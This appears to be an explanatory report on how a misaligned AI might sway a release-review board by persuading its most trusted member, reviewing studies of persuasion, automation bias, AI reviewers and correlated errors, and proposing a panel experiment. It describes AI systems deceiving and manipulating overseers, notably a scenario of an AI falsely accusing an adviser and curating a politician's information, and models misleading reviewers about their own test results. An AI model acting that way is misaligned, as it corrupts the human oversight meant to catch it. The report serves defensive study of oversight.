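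The education researcher Stephen Downes points out that GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a current model may respond to criticism quite differently. Downes also doubts that the task had a correct answer. If it didn't, GPT-4 may sometimes have been defending a reasonable choice.

The size of the study is also unclear, perhaps because only 72 of the consultants challenged the answers. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the number of consultants as 244. Walsh's account describes GPT-4's tactics in detail but doesn't include the number of consultants who yielded to them, so a board can't use the study to estimate how likely the engineer is to change his mind.

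It does show why asking a model to justify itself is a poor check on its answer. After a long argument, the engineer may feel he has tested the explanation when he has only heard the model defend it several times. The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat, which for him could mean rerunning the odd tests himself and reading the raw logs before he sees the model's account of them.

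Training people to use AI may not protect them either. In BCG's 2023 research on ChatGPT, reported by McGlauflin (2023), some participants had half an hour of training that covered the tool's limitations. Their performance on a business problem fell further than that of untrained participants, apparently because they became overconfident.

### Doctors, judges and executives

No published experiment appears to have tested how far an AI can persuade judges or public officials about their own work. The nearest evidence on judges concerns the influence of sympathy for one side in a case. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) draws on an experiment in which 31 US federal judges decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The judges were influenced by how sympathetic the defendant seemed, although this was legally irrelevant, while law students given the same case were not. But *Silicon Formalism*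 (2026) describes a later experiment in which judges did not favour the more sympathetic side. Long professional experience may not protect people from irrelevant considerations, but these results don't show that it makes them more vulnerable.

There is more evidence on doctors, though most of it is about how they respond to wrong advice given without supporting arguments. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

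| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience clearly helped, but even the most experienced group got most of the misleading cases wrong. The study took place in a laboratory with an unusually high rate of errors, so the percentages may not carry over to a hospital. The ten correct suggestions at the start are the most worrying detail for a board, because an engineer who has found a model right about everything he can check may stop checking its next answer.

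*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports another trial, of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and were free to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the score averages all six cases, the difference was probably larger on the three cases with errors.

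People also seem to defer to an AI more when its answer is hard to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites evidence for this. It also cites evidence that junior doctors and non-specialists agree with wrong AI advice more often than others do, and that giving reasons for an AI's advice doesn't reliably help people reject bad advice and can sometimes make them trust it more. The findings on hard-to-check answers and on giving reasons matter to a review board, whose hardest question is often why a model behaved as it did.

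Some of the evidence from medicine is more encouraging. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, researchers tested whether doctors simply adopted a chatbot's written assessments of their patients. The researchers could barely distinguish these doctors' clinical notes from those of doctors who had received no assessment, and the two groups did not differ significantly in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. The doctors evidently did not copy the chatbot wholesale. However, the chatbot wasn't trying to mislead them, and they could question and examine the patients themselves. A board member may have no equally independent source of information about a model.

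Senior managers are perhaps the professionals most like board members. In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (2025), Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price. Those who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts got worse, while those who talked to one another became more cautious and their forecasts improved. Because they forecast only one company's share price, luck could explain which forecasts turned out better, but it is less likely to explain the difference in confidence.

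### Persuasion or deference?

The radiologists changed their ratings without hearing any argument, so "persuasion" may be the wrong name for the danger. Readers of a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong disagreed about this. The post, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, argues that a powerful AI would gain influence mainly by being useful, and that people are therefore wrong to picture a persuasive AI as a salesman.

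In the post's main example, a politician relies on an AI that gives good advice. The politician once ignores its warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state has to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Later, after the politician has learned to listen to the AI, it falsely reports that one of the politician's longtime advisers is disloyal.

The AI also controls much of what the politician reads. It chooses which documents to pass on and summarises them, and when the politician asks for the case against its claim, it offers the weakest arguments available. Staff and outside experts use the same AI, so half a dozen sources that seem to confirm the claim all trace back to it. Refusing to trust the AI also puts the politician at a disadvantage, because people who check everything work more slowly than rivals who don't.

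The author predicts that an AI that does every remote job better than people and makes AI research 100 times faster could persuade most people of something "slightly crazy", but probably not that 1 + 1 = 3. The author offers no experiment to support this.

A commenter replied that an AI like this would be in a similar position to a human technical adviser. Such advisers often exaggerate the dangers in their own field or have political biases, and politicians sometimes trust them too much or too little, but democracies have coped. The commenter expected AI to be much worse only if decision-makers could no longer understand the issues at all, even with help from advisers who argued against one another.

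The author answered that an AI would reach many more decision-makers than a human adviser could, and would do much more of their thinking for them. The commenter agreed that people would be strongly tempted to defer to an AI that capable, but thought it misleading to call this persuasion, since the story hardly depends on how persuasive the AI is. The author had already conceded that the AI might not need to be very good at persuasion.

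The medical evidence supports the commenter on that last point. Doctors followed bad advice from systems that gave them a rating or a diagnosis without trying to persuade them. But the AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' study changed participants' minds in a quarter of an hour, even though they had no history with it and no particular reason to defer to it. A board faces both persuasion and deference, and they leave different evidence. A transcript would show a model overwhelming the engineer with claims, but it might show nothing unusual if he accepted the model's summary of a log he would once have read himself. To detect deference, the board would have to ask him what he has stopped checking.

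Some deference is sensible. If a model has explained 50 bugs correctly, the engineer has good reason to expect its next bug explanation to be right. That record gives him much less reason to trust the model's explanation of why it behaved better during tests, because a misaligned model could be accurate about ordinary bugs and misleading about itself. Similarly, people often accept a surgeon's account of an operation but would want someone else to investigate whether the surgeon had made a mistake.

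### Is the trusted member harder to move?

The engineer's expertise should make him harder to mislead than his colleagues, and the mammogram study offers a rough estimate of how much harder. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by about 37 percentage points among the very experienced radiologists and about 60 among the inexperienced ones. If an AI could likewise move the engineer about 0.6 times as far as the chair, the two routes would be about equally effective after three rounds of simple averaging. This is only an illustration, since a drop in accuracy on mammograms differs from a shift in someone's estimate of risk.

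His reputation gives him a reason to be careful, since he has more to lose than the administrator if he approves a dangerous model. But once he has told the panel that the odd results are harmless, it may also make him reluctant to reverse himself a second time.

Spending a lot of time with the model probably makes a trusted member easier to persuade, but the evidence is thin. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, covert persuasion had a larger effect on the chatbot's heaviest users and on people who already trusted it. The effect on people who trusted it was 0.060 standard deviations, compared with 0.021 for the rest, but a difference that big could easily be due to chance. The study followed people for only about three months, while an engineer may have worked with the same family of models for years.

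Overload is a more serious problem for him than for anyone else on the panel. A typical conversation in the 2026 experiments contained 37 claims. If he spent five minutes checking each one, a quarter of an hour of talk would take him about three hours to check. Over a month of daily sessions, he would have to take most of the claims on trust. His colleagues hear only his conclusions, so they aren't overloaded, but they also can't tell which claims he checked.

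The engineer may also have nobody to ask for a second opinion, since he is the only member of his panel who can follow a test log. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* describes German doctors in a similar position. The doctors, who were training as GPs, told interviewers that having few colleagues at hand made AI more useful to them and also made them more likely to accept its suggestions without enough checking. Many thought the final decision would always be theirs, but three described cases in which an AI's answer had come close to influencing them strongly.

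The first example of the indirect route used an invented 0.3 chance of convincing the engineer, and nothing in the research supports that figure over 0.1 or 0.5. If the panel sends him to the model and has a 0.6 chance of following him, the indirect route succeeds 6% of the time at 0.1 and 30% at 0.5. A board should work with the whole range until someone has tested AI persuasion on experts doing this kind of review.

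## When some of the reviewers are AI systems

AI systems now do some of the reviewing. Anthropic's August risk report included an assessment by the company's own model, and a board member may use AI to summarise a long file or explain a test log. If several members rely on the same system, it may have more influence than any one of them and in effect be the trusted member, even though it has no seat or vote.

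Suppose the invented panel gives an AI reviewer the test logs and circulates its report. The economist and the administrator now have a source besides the engineer. But unlike a colleague's estimate, the report's estimate doesn't change during the discussion. If all five members start with the same estimate and give the report's a weight of 0.2 in every round, simple averaging moves them 49% of the way to it after three rounds and eventually all the way. If they instead draw each new estimate 70% from their initial one, as in Friedkin and Johnsen's rule, they never move more than about 8% of the way.

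Anyone who wanted the release approved might then try to mislead the AI reviewer instead of the engineer. Researchers don't appear to have tested this on a board, but they have studied groups made up only of models and groups that mix models with people.

### A model that takes advice from other models

In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had one model answer questions after reading answers and reasons from five others. They secretly told some of the five to argue for a particular wrong answer, and the rest tried to answer correctly.

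The table shows how often the deciding model was right. GPT-4o, advised by copies of itself, answered difficult science and engineering questions. The reasoning model o4-mini, advised by GPT-4o, answered questions about people of different races. The text for these questions did not contain the answer, so the correct response was "unknown".

| Misleading advisers out of five | GPT-4o, science and engineering | o4-mini, correct answer "unknown" |
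|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.8% | 99.0% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 98.8% |
| 2 | 47.8% | 98.6% |
| 3 | 41.2% | 66.8% |
| 4 | 29.3% | 54.7% |
| 5 | 19.5% | 27.8% |

A single misleading adviser made little difference, but three often changed the answer. With two, GPT-4o still did about as well as it did alone (46.8%). o4-mini was more resistant when the text contained the answer, and got 88% right against three misleading advisers. This is a concern for a board, because o4-mini more easily gave up the answer that the evidence doesn't settle the question, which is often the right conclusion about a new model.

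When the only misleading adviser in a group wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence, the accuracy of the deciding model, the mid-sized Qwen2.5 14B, fell by about 10 points on questions whose text contained the answer. The other advisers appear to have kept to one sentence, so the model may have been responding to the only full explanation it had.

More capable advisers also had more influence, but mainly when several of them were misleading. Qwen2.5 7B, a smaller model, got 29.9% of exam questions right against three misleading copies of itself and 22.6% against three copies of the larger Qwen. With only one misleading adviser, it got 38.8% right against a copy of itself and 37.6% against the larger model. Ko and colleagues describe a case in which the small model followed one larger model over four correct advisers, but on that set of questions, using the larger model as the lone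 misleading adviser lowered accuracy by only two points.

Three copies of GPT-4o misled the small Qwen less than three copies of the larger Qwen did (25.2% correct), even though GPT-4o is more capable than either Qwen. The researchers suggest that models are more easily swayed by others in their own family, perhaps because they write alike. If so, a board should avoid an AI reviewer from the same family as the model under review.

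The deciding model had instructions to answer "based on the responses generated by other agents" and not to explain its reasons. A person with those instructions might also side with three colleagues who agreed. The results therefore partly reflect the model following its instructions, although a board that asked an AI to merge several reviews might well give it similar ones. Newer models may also be harder to mislead than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

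### Influence passed from one model to another

The indirect route requires the persuaded person to pass the new view on. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* looked for this in 4,400 simulated discussions of policy statements, such as whether to tax carbon emissions. Each discussion involved 18 to 42 AI agents, linked in the same pattern as a group of real Twitter users. One agent argued for the statement over ten rounds, and in half of the discussions a rival argued against it. After each round, the researchers measured the remaining agents' agreement with the statement on a scale from 0 to 1.

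A lone persuader did worse in the most densely connected of the five networks. Between 22% and 52% of agents in that network, depending on the model, moved at least 0.1 towards its position, compared with 69% to 83% in the other four. The researchers attribute this to the agents' messages to one another drowning out the persuader. But almost all the agents in the dense network already agreed with the persuader at the start, because the simulation gave agents closer to the persuader a more favourable starting view. They had less room to move, which could explain much of the difference. This was also the only dense network, so the result is limited evidence that a board, where everyone hears everyone else, would be harder to persuade.

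Agents not instructed to persuade anyone passed on a persuader's position, but the effect was small. In discussions with two persuaders, hearing the opponent's case from other agents was associated with a total shift of 0.015 to 0.053 over ten rounds, compared with 0.22 to 0.32 for hearing it directly. With a lone persuader, the second-hand effect was close to zero. The agents' own actions affected what they saw next, so these figures may not show cause and effect.

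The lone persuader always occupied the most-followed position in its network, so the study can't show whether an AI would gain more by persuading a board's best-placed member than by persuading anyone else.

When a rival persuader was added, the agents ended up, on average, close to the view their model gave when asked alone. So an opposing voice may protect a group of AI reviewers from one-sided persuasion, but it won't help if the model's own view is wrong.

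Neither set of results reliably predicts how people would respond. The models had no reputation to protect and no history with one another, and copies of one model are more alike than a lawyer and an engineer. Human board members might be harder to persuade because they remember a colleague's past mistakes, or easier because they want to avoid an argument. Simulated boards are useful for planning an experiment, but finding out how people respond requires human participants.

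### AI participants in human groups

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) put people and AI agents in groups of 24. For 40 rounds, random pairs described the same abstract shape in one sentence each, then saw each other's description. The more alike the two descriptions were, the more the participants earned. They knew that a partner might be an AI but not how many AIs were in the group.

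A few AI agents helped the group agree, but agreement fell when agents made up a third or half of the group. On a scale where 1 means identical, the final descriptions had an average similarity of 0.70 with no agents, 0.75 when agents were an eighth of the group, 0.53 at one third, 0.59 at one half, and 0.73 at three quarters.

By then, the people had moved further towards the agents' way of describing the shape than the agents had towards theirs. The group with few agents settled on describing it as something like a sitting rabbit, while the group with many agents listed triangles and squares. People in the second group also agreed less with the final description, even though they used it. Like the jurors who voted against their own judgment, they seem to have gone along with the majority.

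According to Chen and colleagues, the agents influenced the group because their first descriptions were much more alike than people's and because they changed them less over time. When the researchers told agents that made up a third of the group to stick to their own wording, similarity fell by a further 10%, but the agents' influence on the group's ideas, relative to their influence on its vocabulary, more than doubled. A weaker model, which was less consistent from round to round, disrupted agreement much less.

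Suspicion gave people some protection. When they looked back at a sample of their exchanges, they were about 0.46 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to adopt a description they thought an AI had written. This reluctance seemed to disappear in the group that was three quarters AI, but that group had only six people.

Judging by the number of participants, the researchers ran only one group at each share of AI, so some of the differences may come from the particular people in each group. The participants came from Chinese universities and had to write in English, which may have made a fluent partner's wording more attractive. They were also paid for matching descriptions, a task with no right answer. The invented panel with one AI reviewer would be one-sixth AI. That falls between a share that increased agreement and one that reduced it, so the study offers no clear prediction for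 the panel. The study's most useful warning for a board is that several AI reviewers may agree from the start because they are alike, and people may then move towards their view.

### Trust in agreeable AI

A board will usually know which of its reviewers is an AI, but not whether an AI wrote a colleague's comments. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can tell when they are talking to an AI. In 471 groups of three, 786 people held ten-minute text discussions in which they ranked survival equipment, debated a self-driving-car dilemma or planned a film. In many groups, one or two of the three members were undisclosed AI agents.

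Participants identified 32% of the AI agents as AI, but also 28% of the people. On a standard measure of how well they told the two apart, where 0 is guessing, they scored 0.117, which the researchers could not distinguish from 0. Yet a statistical model using features of the conversation picked out the AI in 95% of the groups with two people and one AI. Participants had looked at the wrong features, such as fast replies.

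The participants did respond to the agents' manner. On a seven-point scale, they gave people an average trust rating of 5.47, supportive AI agents 5.57 and agents that challenged others 4.87. Yan and colleagues measured impressions after a short conversation, not the group's decisions. But if board members react the same way, they will trust an AI reviewer less when it raises the objections they need from it.

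An agreeable manner can also make a hidden aim harder to notice. *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* used a questionnaire to rank AI models from accommodating to assertive, then had them play Werewolf. Two of the eight players are secretly werewolves, who eliminate someone each night, and each day all the survivors discuss whom to vote out. The werewolves won 18 of 40 games when accommodating models played them and 4 of 40 when assertive models did.

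The models also differed in ability, and changing the werewolf players also changed their opponents, so manner may not explain the whole gap. All the models were fairly assertive, scoring between 86 and 95 on a scale where 100 is the most assertive. The study included only 20 mixed games, each with one person and seven models, and only 12 people qualified to play in them. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether an accommodating AI would deceive people, but it gives a board no reason to treat a cooperative manner as a sign of good intentions.

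### Is an AI review an independent opinion?

A second reviewer is valuable because they may notice what the first one missed, but they add little if both tend to make the same mistakes. If *k* reviewers are about equally reliable and their errors have an average correlation of *r*, they are worth about *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent reviewers. This equals *k* when *r* is 0 and falls to 1 when *r* is 1.

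*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied this formula to nine AI models that had judged the same 1,000 items. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth only 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

With the same correlation, three AI reviewers would be worth about 1.7 independent ones, and no number of them would be worth more than 2.6. A board that hears three AI systems approve a release has much less evidence than three independent approvals would provide.

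In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models were worth only 3.51 independent judges, even when all ten agreed. Varying the model family, instruction style or training run did not eliminate the shared errors. In one dataset, though, models from the same family shared more errors, so using models from different developers may help somewhat.

These numbers come from short tasks, so a board can't use them as an exact discount for a safety review. People's errors are correlated too, especially when they have read the same papers. The fair comparison is between adding an AI reviewer and adding another person, and neither paper's figures are enough to make it.

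If the engineer and the lawyer both rely on the panel's AI reviewer to explain the odd test results, the panel has only one reading of the logs, however many members agree. The AI's review is a separate opinion only if the engineer formed his view without the AI's help and the AI had not seen his view.

A board can look for this problem by including AI systems in its questionnaire on influence, so that members also name any AI they consult and give it points. If the engineer gives 40 points to a model and the others give him 40, the model may have the most influence on the panel even though only he uses it.

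An AI reviewer can be useful even if it isn't independent. If it finds a fault in the company's tests and the engineer can reproduce it, the fault is real whichever system found it. The board needs to be more careful when the AI reports no faults, because the other reviewers can't check that without repeating much of the review.

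## Testing the risk by experiment

No published experiment appears to test all three steps of the indirect route in human groups. A board has to combine studies of garment workers and doctors who influenced colleagues without any AI with studies of survey volunteers who talked to an AI but never had to convince anyone else. A single experiment could test all three steps, and researchers have already developed most of the components.

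In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three people a hiring decision with a known right answer. Each member held some facts that the others lacked, so a group could identify the best candidate only by pooling them. In a third of the groups, GPT-5 sent each member private messages, and in another third it wrote to the whole group. It summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and questioned early agreement. With either kind of help, all three members chose the best candidate in 56.5% of groups, compared with 32.6% without it. Private messages from an AI can therefore change a group's decision. But this AI wrote to every member, wasn't given the right answer and was meant to help the group.

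An AI can also shift a decision without the group noticing. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked groups of three to divide a real donation budget among charities. AI facilitators changed some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points but did not reliably increase agreement. Participants preferred having a facilitator, and they reported more trust in the process under the same conditions where the facilitators shifted the money.

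In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), people thought a question through with an AI before discussing it in groups, much as the invented engineer did. The gap between the most extreme opinions in their groups then narrowed about 50% more than in control groups. However, the AI did not target one member in order to influence the rest.

In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki (2025) had an AI argue with a person while a second AI listened. People changed their attitudes more when the second AI was persuaded, especially after an icebreaker session, and less when it resisted. This resembles carry-over, but the second listener was an AI they had only just met.

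### A design with six arms

In the proposed experiment, consenting volunteers form panels of five and judge invented cases about whether to release an AI model. Each panel has a chair whose decision is final. The researchers decide in advance whether each model has a serious fault, and anyone who can read the test logs can find evidence for the right answer there.

The panel needs a member whom the others have good reason to trust. Researchers could choose one person at random, train them to read the logs, and let the panel work through several practice cases with feedback. Colleagues would then see that the training helps, and the researchers could use a questionnaire to confirm that they follow the trained member. The choice should be random because people who earn trust without such training may also be more talkative or more stubborn, and the experiment could not then separate the effects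 of trust from those of personality. The researchers would also pick the chair at random from the other four members.

Every member then spends 20 minutes alone with an AI. Most of these conversations are about something unrelated, but in five of the six arms the AI argues about the case with one member. Everyone has the same timetable, so the others can't tell from it which member that was.

| Whom the AI addresses | Its argument | What the arm is for |
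|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | Shows how often panels are wrong without persuasion |
| The trusted member | For the wrong answer | Tests the indirect route once an AI has reached the right person |
| The chair | For the wrong answer | Tests the direct route |
| One of the other three, at random | For the wrong answer | Shows how much damage an AI does through a member with no special standing |
| Whichever member the AI chooses | For the wrong answer | Tests whether an AI can find a member worth persuading |
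| The trusted member | For the right answer | Shows whether panels gain from good advice |

If panels make more wrong decisions when the AI persuades the trusted member, that would show that an AI can influence a panel through one member. It would not show that trust is the reason, because persuading any other member might have done as much harm. If panels were wrong 45% of the time after the AI spoke to the trusted member and 44% after it spoke to one of the other three, a board would gain little by protecting the trusted member alone.

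In the arm where the AI chooses whom to address, it could have the records of the practice cases, as an outsider might have some old minutes. Its results should be compared with those of a random pick from all five members. Suppose wrong decisions reach 45% when the AI addresses the trusted member, 40% when it addresses the chair and 35% when it addresses one of the others. A random pick would then produce 0.2 × 45 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.6 × 35, or 38%, so an AI that can choose well would have to exceed 38%. If it usually picked someone other than the trusted member and still caused more than 45% of panels to decide wrongly, the questionnaire probably identified the wrong person as the trusted member.

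### Why the AI must sometimes be right

Without the last arm, in which the AI gives the trusted member the right answer, the experiment could make any useful adviser look dangerous. Suppose panels are wrong 30% of the time on their own, 45% when the AI misleads the trusted member, and 15% when it gives that member the right answer. The panels are then following the trusted member whether that member is right or wrong, and a rule that cut off contact with the AI would remove the benefit along with the harm. If panels were still wrong 29% of the time when the AI gave the right answer, the same rule would remove almost no benefit.

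Many existing experiments can't make this distinction because their questions have no right answer. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* acknowledges that the opinion shift it found could have come from careful reflection or from undesirable steering by the AI. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes a better design for individual decision-makers. Participants received either consistently helpful or mixed advice, without knowing whether the adviser was a person or an AI.

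The cases should include safe models as well as faulty ones, because members might learn to refuse everything if every model were faulty. Researchers should report wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals separately, since a board will usually fear wrongful approvals much more. The sample sizes below would then apply to each kind of case.

### What to record

Members should give a sealed judgment three times: after reading the papers, after talking to the AI, and after the discussion. Each time, they estimate the chance of a serious fault and say whether they would approve the release. Without the second judgment, nobody can tell whether an attempt failed because the AI didn't convince the trusted member or because that member didn't convince the panel.

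With all three, researchers can calculate how much of the change in trusted members' estimates passed to their colleagues. Suppose the AI lowers trusted members' estimates of the risk by an average of 20 points before discussion, compared with panels where it addressed nobody, and their colleagues' estimates end up 8 points lower. The colleagues never heard the AI's case, so its effect on them must have come through the trusted member. The share passed on is 8/20, or 0.4.

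The same method works for decisions. If the AI changes the answers of 40% of trusted members and wrong decisions rise from 30% to 45%, the panel followed about three in eight of the changed answers (15/40). This estimate will be a little too high if the AI also made some members argue less firmly without changing their answers.

Researchers could find out who influenced whom by having members hand out chips after the meeting, as in the 2019 experiments on group discussion, and comparing the distribution of chips with the sealed judgments. They should also log who opened the test results, because a panel that made the right decision without anyone reading them was probably lucky.

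People may be slower to abandon a view once they have written it down. Some panels in each arm should therefore skip the sealed judgments, so researchers can check whether recording them changes the decision.

### How many panels it would take

The members of a panel influence one another, so researchers have to count panels and not people. For two arms in which the shares of wrong decisions are p₁ and p₂, the number of panels needed in each arm is about

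(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a rise from 30% to 45% requires a sample of about 160 in each group, calculated as 7.85 × 0.4575 / 0.0225. The 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, computed before rounding. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

| Wrong decisions in the two arms | Panels per arm | People in four arms |
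|---|---|---|
| 30% and 45% | 160 | 3,200 |
| 30% and 40% | 350 | 7,000 |
| 40% and 45% | 1,530 | 30,600 |

The first row might describe a comparison between panels where the AI addressed nobody and panels where it addressed the trusted member. But a board also needs to know whether persuading the trusted member does more harm than persuading somebody else, and that difference could easily be only five points, as in the last row. An experiment with 160 panels per arm could establish that persuasion spreads through a panel without showing which member to protect.

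Even the smallest version of the experiment, with four arms of 160 panels each, would need 640 panels, which is large by current standards. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), a study of AI facilitation, had 1,475 people in 281 live groups. Adding the arm where the AI chooses and the arm where the AI is right would bring the total to 960 panels and 4,800 people.

People also drop out, and one dropout can make a whole panel unusable. In their main study, Parisi and colleagues recruited 796 people, but only 675 finished in complete groups. An earlier study kept 204 of 258. Both had recruited almost exactly the number their formula required, so they ended up with 225 groups instead of about 264, and 68 instead of 86. If people drop out of panels of five at the same rates, 68% to 76% of panels will stay complete, and a study that needs 3,200 people must recruit 4,200 to 4,700. Researchers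 should also check whether some arms lose more panels than others. If members who distrust the AI leave more often, the remaining panels will seem easier to persuade than the full set would have been.

Paying 4,200 people for a three-hour session would cost about $190,000 at the $15 an hour that Parisi and colleagues paid, and paying experts would cost far more.

Researchers could save money by having each panel judge four cases, one in each of the four main arms. About 160 panels, or 800 people, would then be enough to detect the rise from 30% to 45%, even if a panel's results on different cases are unrelated. Parisi and colleagues ran all three of their conditions in every group. Doing this is riskier in a persuasion experiment, because a member who catches the AI misleading them on one case will be warier on the next. Researchers would have to vary the order and withhold the right answers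 until the end.

### Cheaper tests and what they miss

Simulated panels are the cheapest to run because language models play all the members, but they can misrepresent how groups reach agreement. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) used AI agents to replay 100 recorded human discussions of a logic puzzle. Each agent started from the answer one participant had given before the discussion.

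Of the 45 human groups in which everyone spoke, 51% ended in full agreement, compared with 85% of the simulated groups with the model in chat mode and 96% in reasoning mode. When Shao changed the puzzle's symbols so that the agents could not recall the famous answer, the reasoning agents still agreed almost every time, and 74% of all their groups agreed on a wrong answer.

Two other differences matter for the indirect route. About a fifth of the people never posted a message, but the agents almost always did, so simulations leave out members who silently go along. Only 17% of the reasoning agents kept their assigned answer to the end. A simulated engineer might therefore drop the view that an AI had supposedly persuaded him to hold, because the underlying model tends toward a different one.

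A board can't correct for this by assuming that real panels agree somewhat less, because Shao's agents agreed too little in a small comparison with a classroom ethics discussion, which had no right answer. Release decisions have elements of both tasks.

Simulated people reproduce some human patterns. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) reports that AI jurors, like human ones, tend to stick to early impressions, although its simplified court leaves out much of a real trial. Simulations are good enough to find confusing instructions or overly easy cases before researchers pay volunteers.

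Recorded human discussions avoid some of these problems. Shao's discussions came from DeliData, a public collection of 500 text discussions among 1,974 people that includes each person's answers before and after the discussion. Researchers could use it to study how often groups follow a member who starts out wrong, but no AI had persuaded that member, and nobody assigned the wrong answers at random.

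Alternatively, volunteers could read a panel's transcript and then vote. Each would read one of two versions, with the specialist recommending release in one and delay in the other. Each reader would be a separate data point, so 160 readers could replace 160 panels. But the readers would have no history with the specialist and could not ask questions.

One-to-one tests cover only the step of convincing the trusted member. They are cheap. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports paying people $2.50 for a written conversation with an AI, which typically took about nine minutes. A board could combine the result with its table of influence weights, but it would have to assume that the persuaded member defends the new view well. An engineer might be convinced during the conversation but be unable to reconstruct the argument later, when the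 lawyer asks a simple question.

### What developers and governments test in 2026

Google DeepMind has published the most detailed test by a developer. In September 2025, the company added harmful manipulation to the dangers its safety framework covers (Google DeepMind, 2025), and it describes the threshold as concerning "direct human-AI interactions" (Google DeepMind, 2026). The current version of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, 3.1, lists manipulation under misuse, separately from misalignment. That classification fits a person who uses an AI to manipulate others better than it fits an AI that tries to influence its own overseers.

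*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a policy, an investment or a food supplement, then either discussed it with the model or read cards that favoured one side. In some conversations, the researchers instructed the model to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear. In others, they gave it a hidden goal without those instructions and told it not to deceive anyone. Afterwards participants gave their opinion again and could commit some of their bonus money.

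On policy topics, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique when it was told to use them, and 8.8% did when it was not. Yet the two versions were often about equally effective. A board could therefore search the engineer's transcripts for threats or flattery, find none, and still miss successful persuasion. The model's advantage over the cards was large in finance and small in health, and results in India usually differed from those in the other two countries. None of these results is a reliable guide to how technical reviewers would respond to a release case.

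Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that studying one-to-one conversations only partly addresses the manipulation of groups. They found that the model used manipulative techniques more often with simulated people than with real ones, which is another reason to distrust simulations.

Anthropic has tested whether its model Mythos 5.1 can run an influence campaign. A version trained to be helpful without the usual refusals scored in the range linked to the company's "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. But the test used simulated targets and appears saturated, meaning it can no longer tell strong models apart.

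FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, tests whether models will agree to persuade at all. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied with requests to argue for extreme positions, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly all of them. A model's refusal to promote terrorism is weak evidence that it would also refuse to argue that its own odd test results are harmless, because that argument sounds like an ordinary technical discussion.

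The UK government's AI Security Institute took part in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. None of these tests puts a model in contact with one member of a group and then measures what the group decides. A developer's statement that its model passed a manipulation test is therefore not direct evidence about whether persuading one board member would change the board's decision.

### Consent, and the Reddit experiment

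People behave more naturally when they don't know they are in an experiment, so researchers might want to test this risk on people who haven't been told. A team at the University of Zurich did something similar between November 2024 and March 2025. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) report in *How Far Did They Go?* that the team used undisclosed AI accounts to argue with users of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts posted 1,532 comments. To personalise some of them, other AI models guessed users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

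Many of the accounts also used false identities. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of the comments claimed a personal identity or experience, such as being a trauma counsellor. The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only after it had ended. When the moderators made it public in April 2025, Reddit's chief legal officer called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, the lead researcher received a formal warning, and the draft paper was no longer publicly available.

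The researchers also lost much of their evidence because of the secrecy. The released comments don't record which model or method produced each one, so other scientists can't use them to find out what worked.

A covert test on a sitting board would be worse. Its members are few and easy to identify, their decisions affect other people, and a planted falsehood could end up in a real approval. Even a board that agrees to a test should use an invented case and keep it well apart from its real work.

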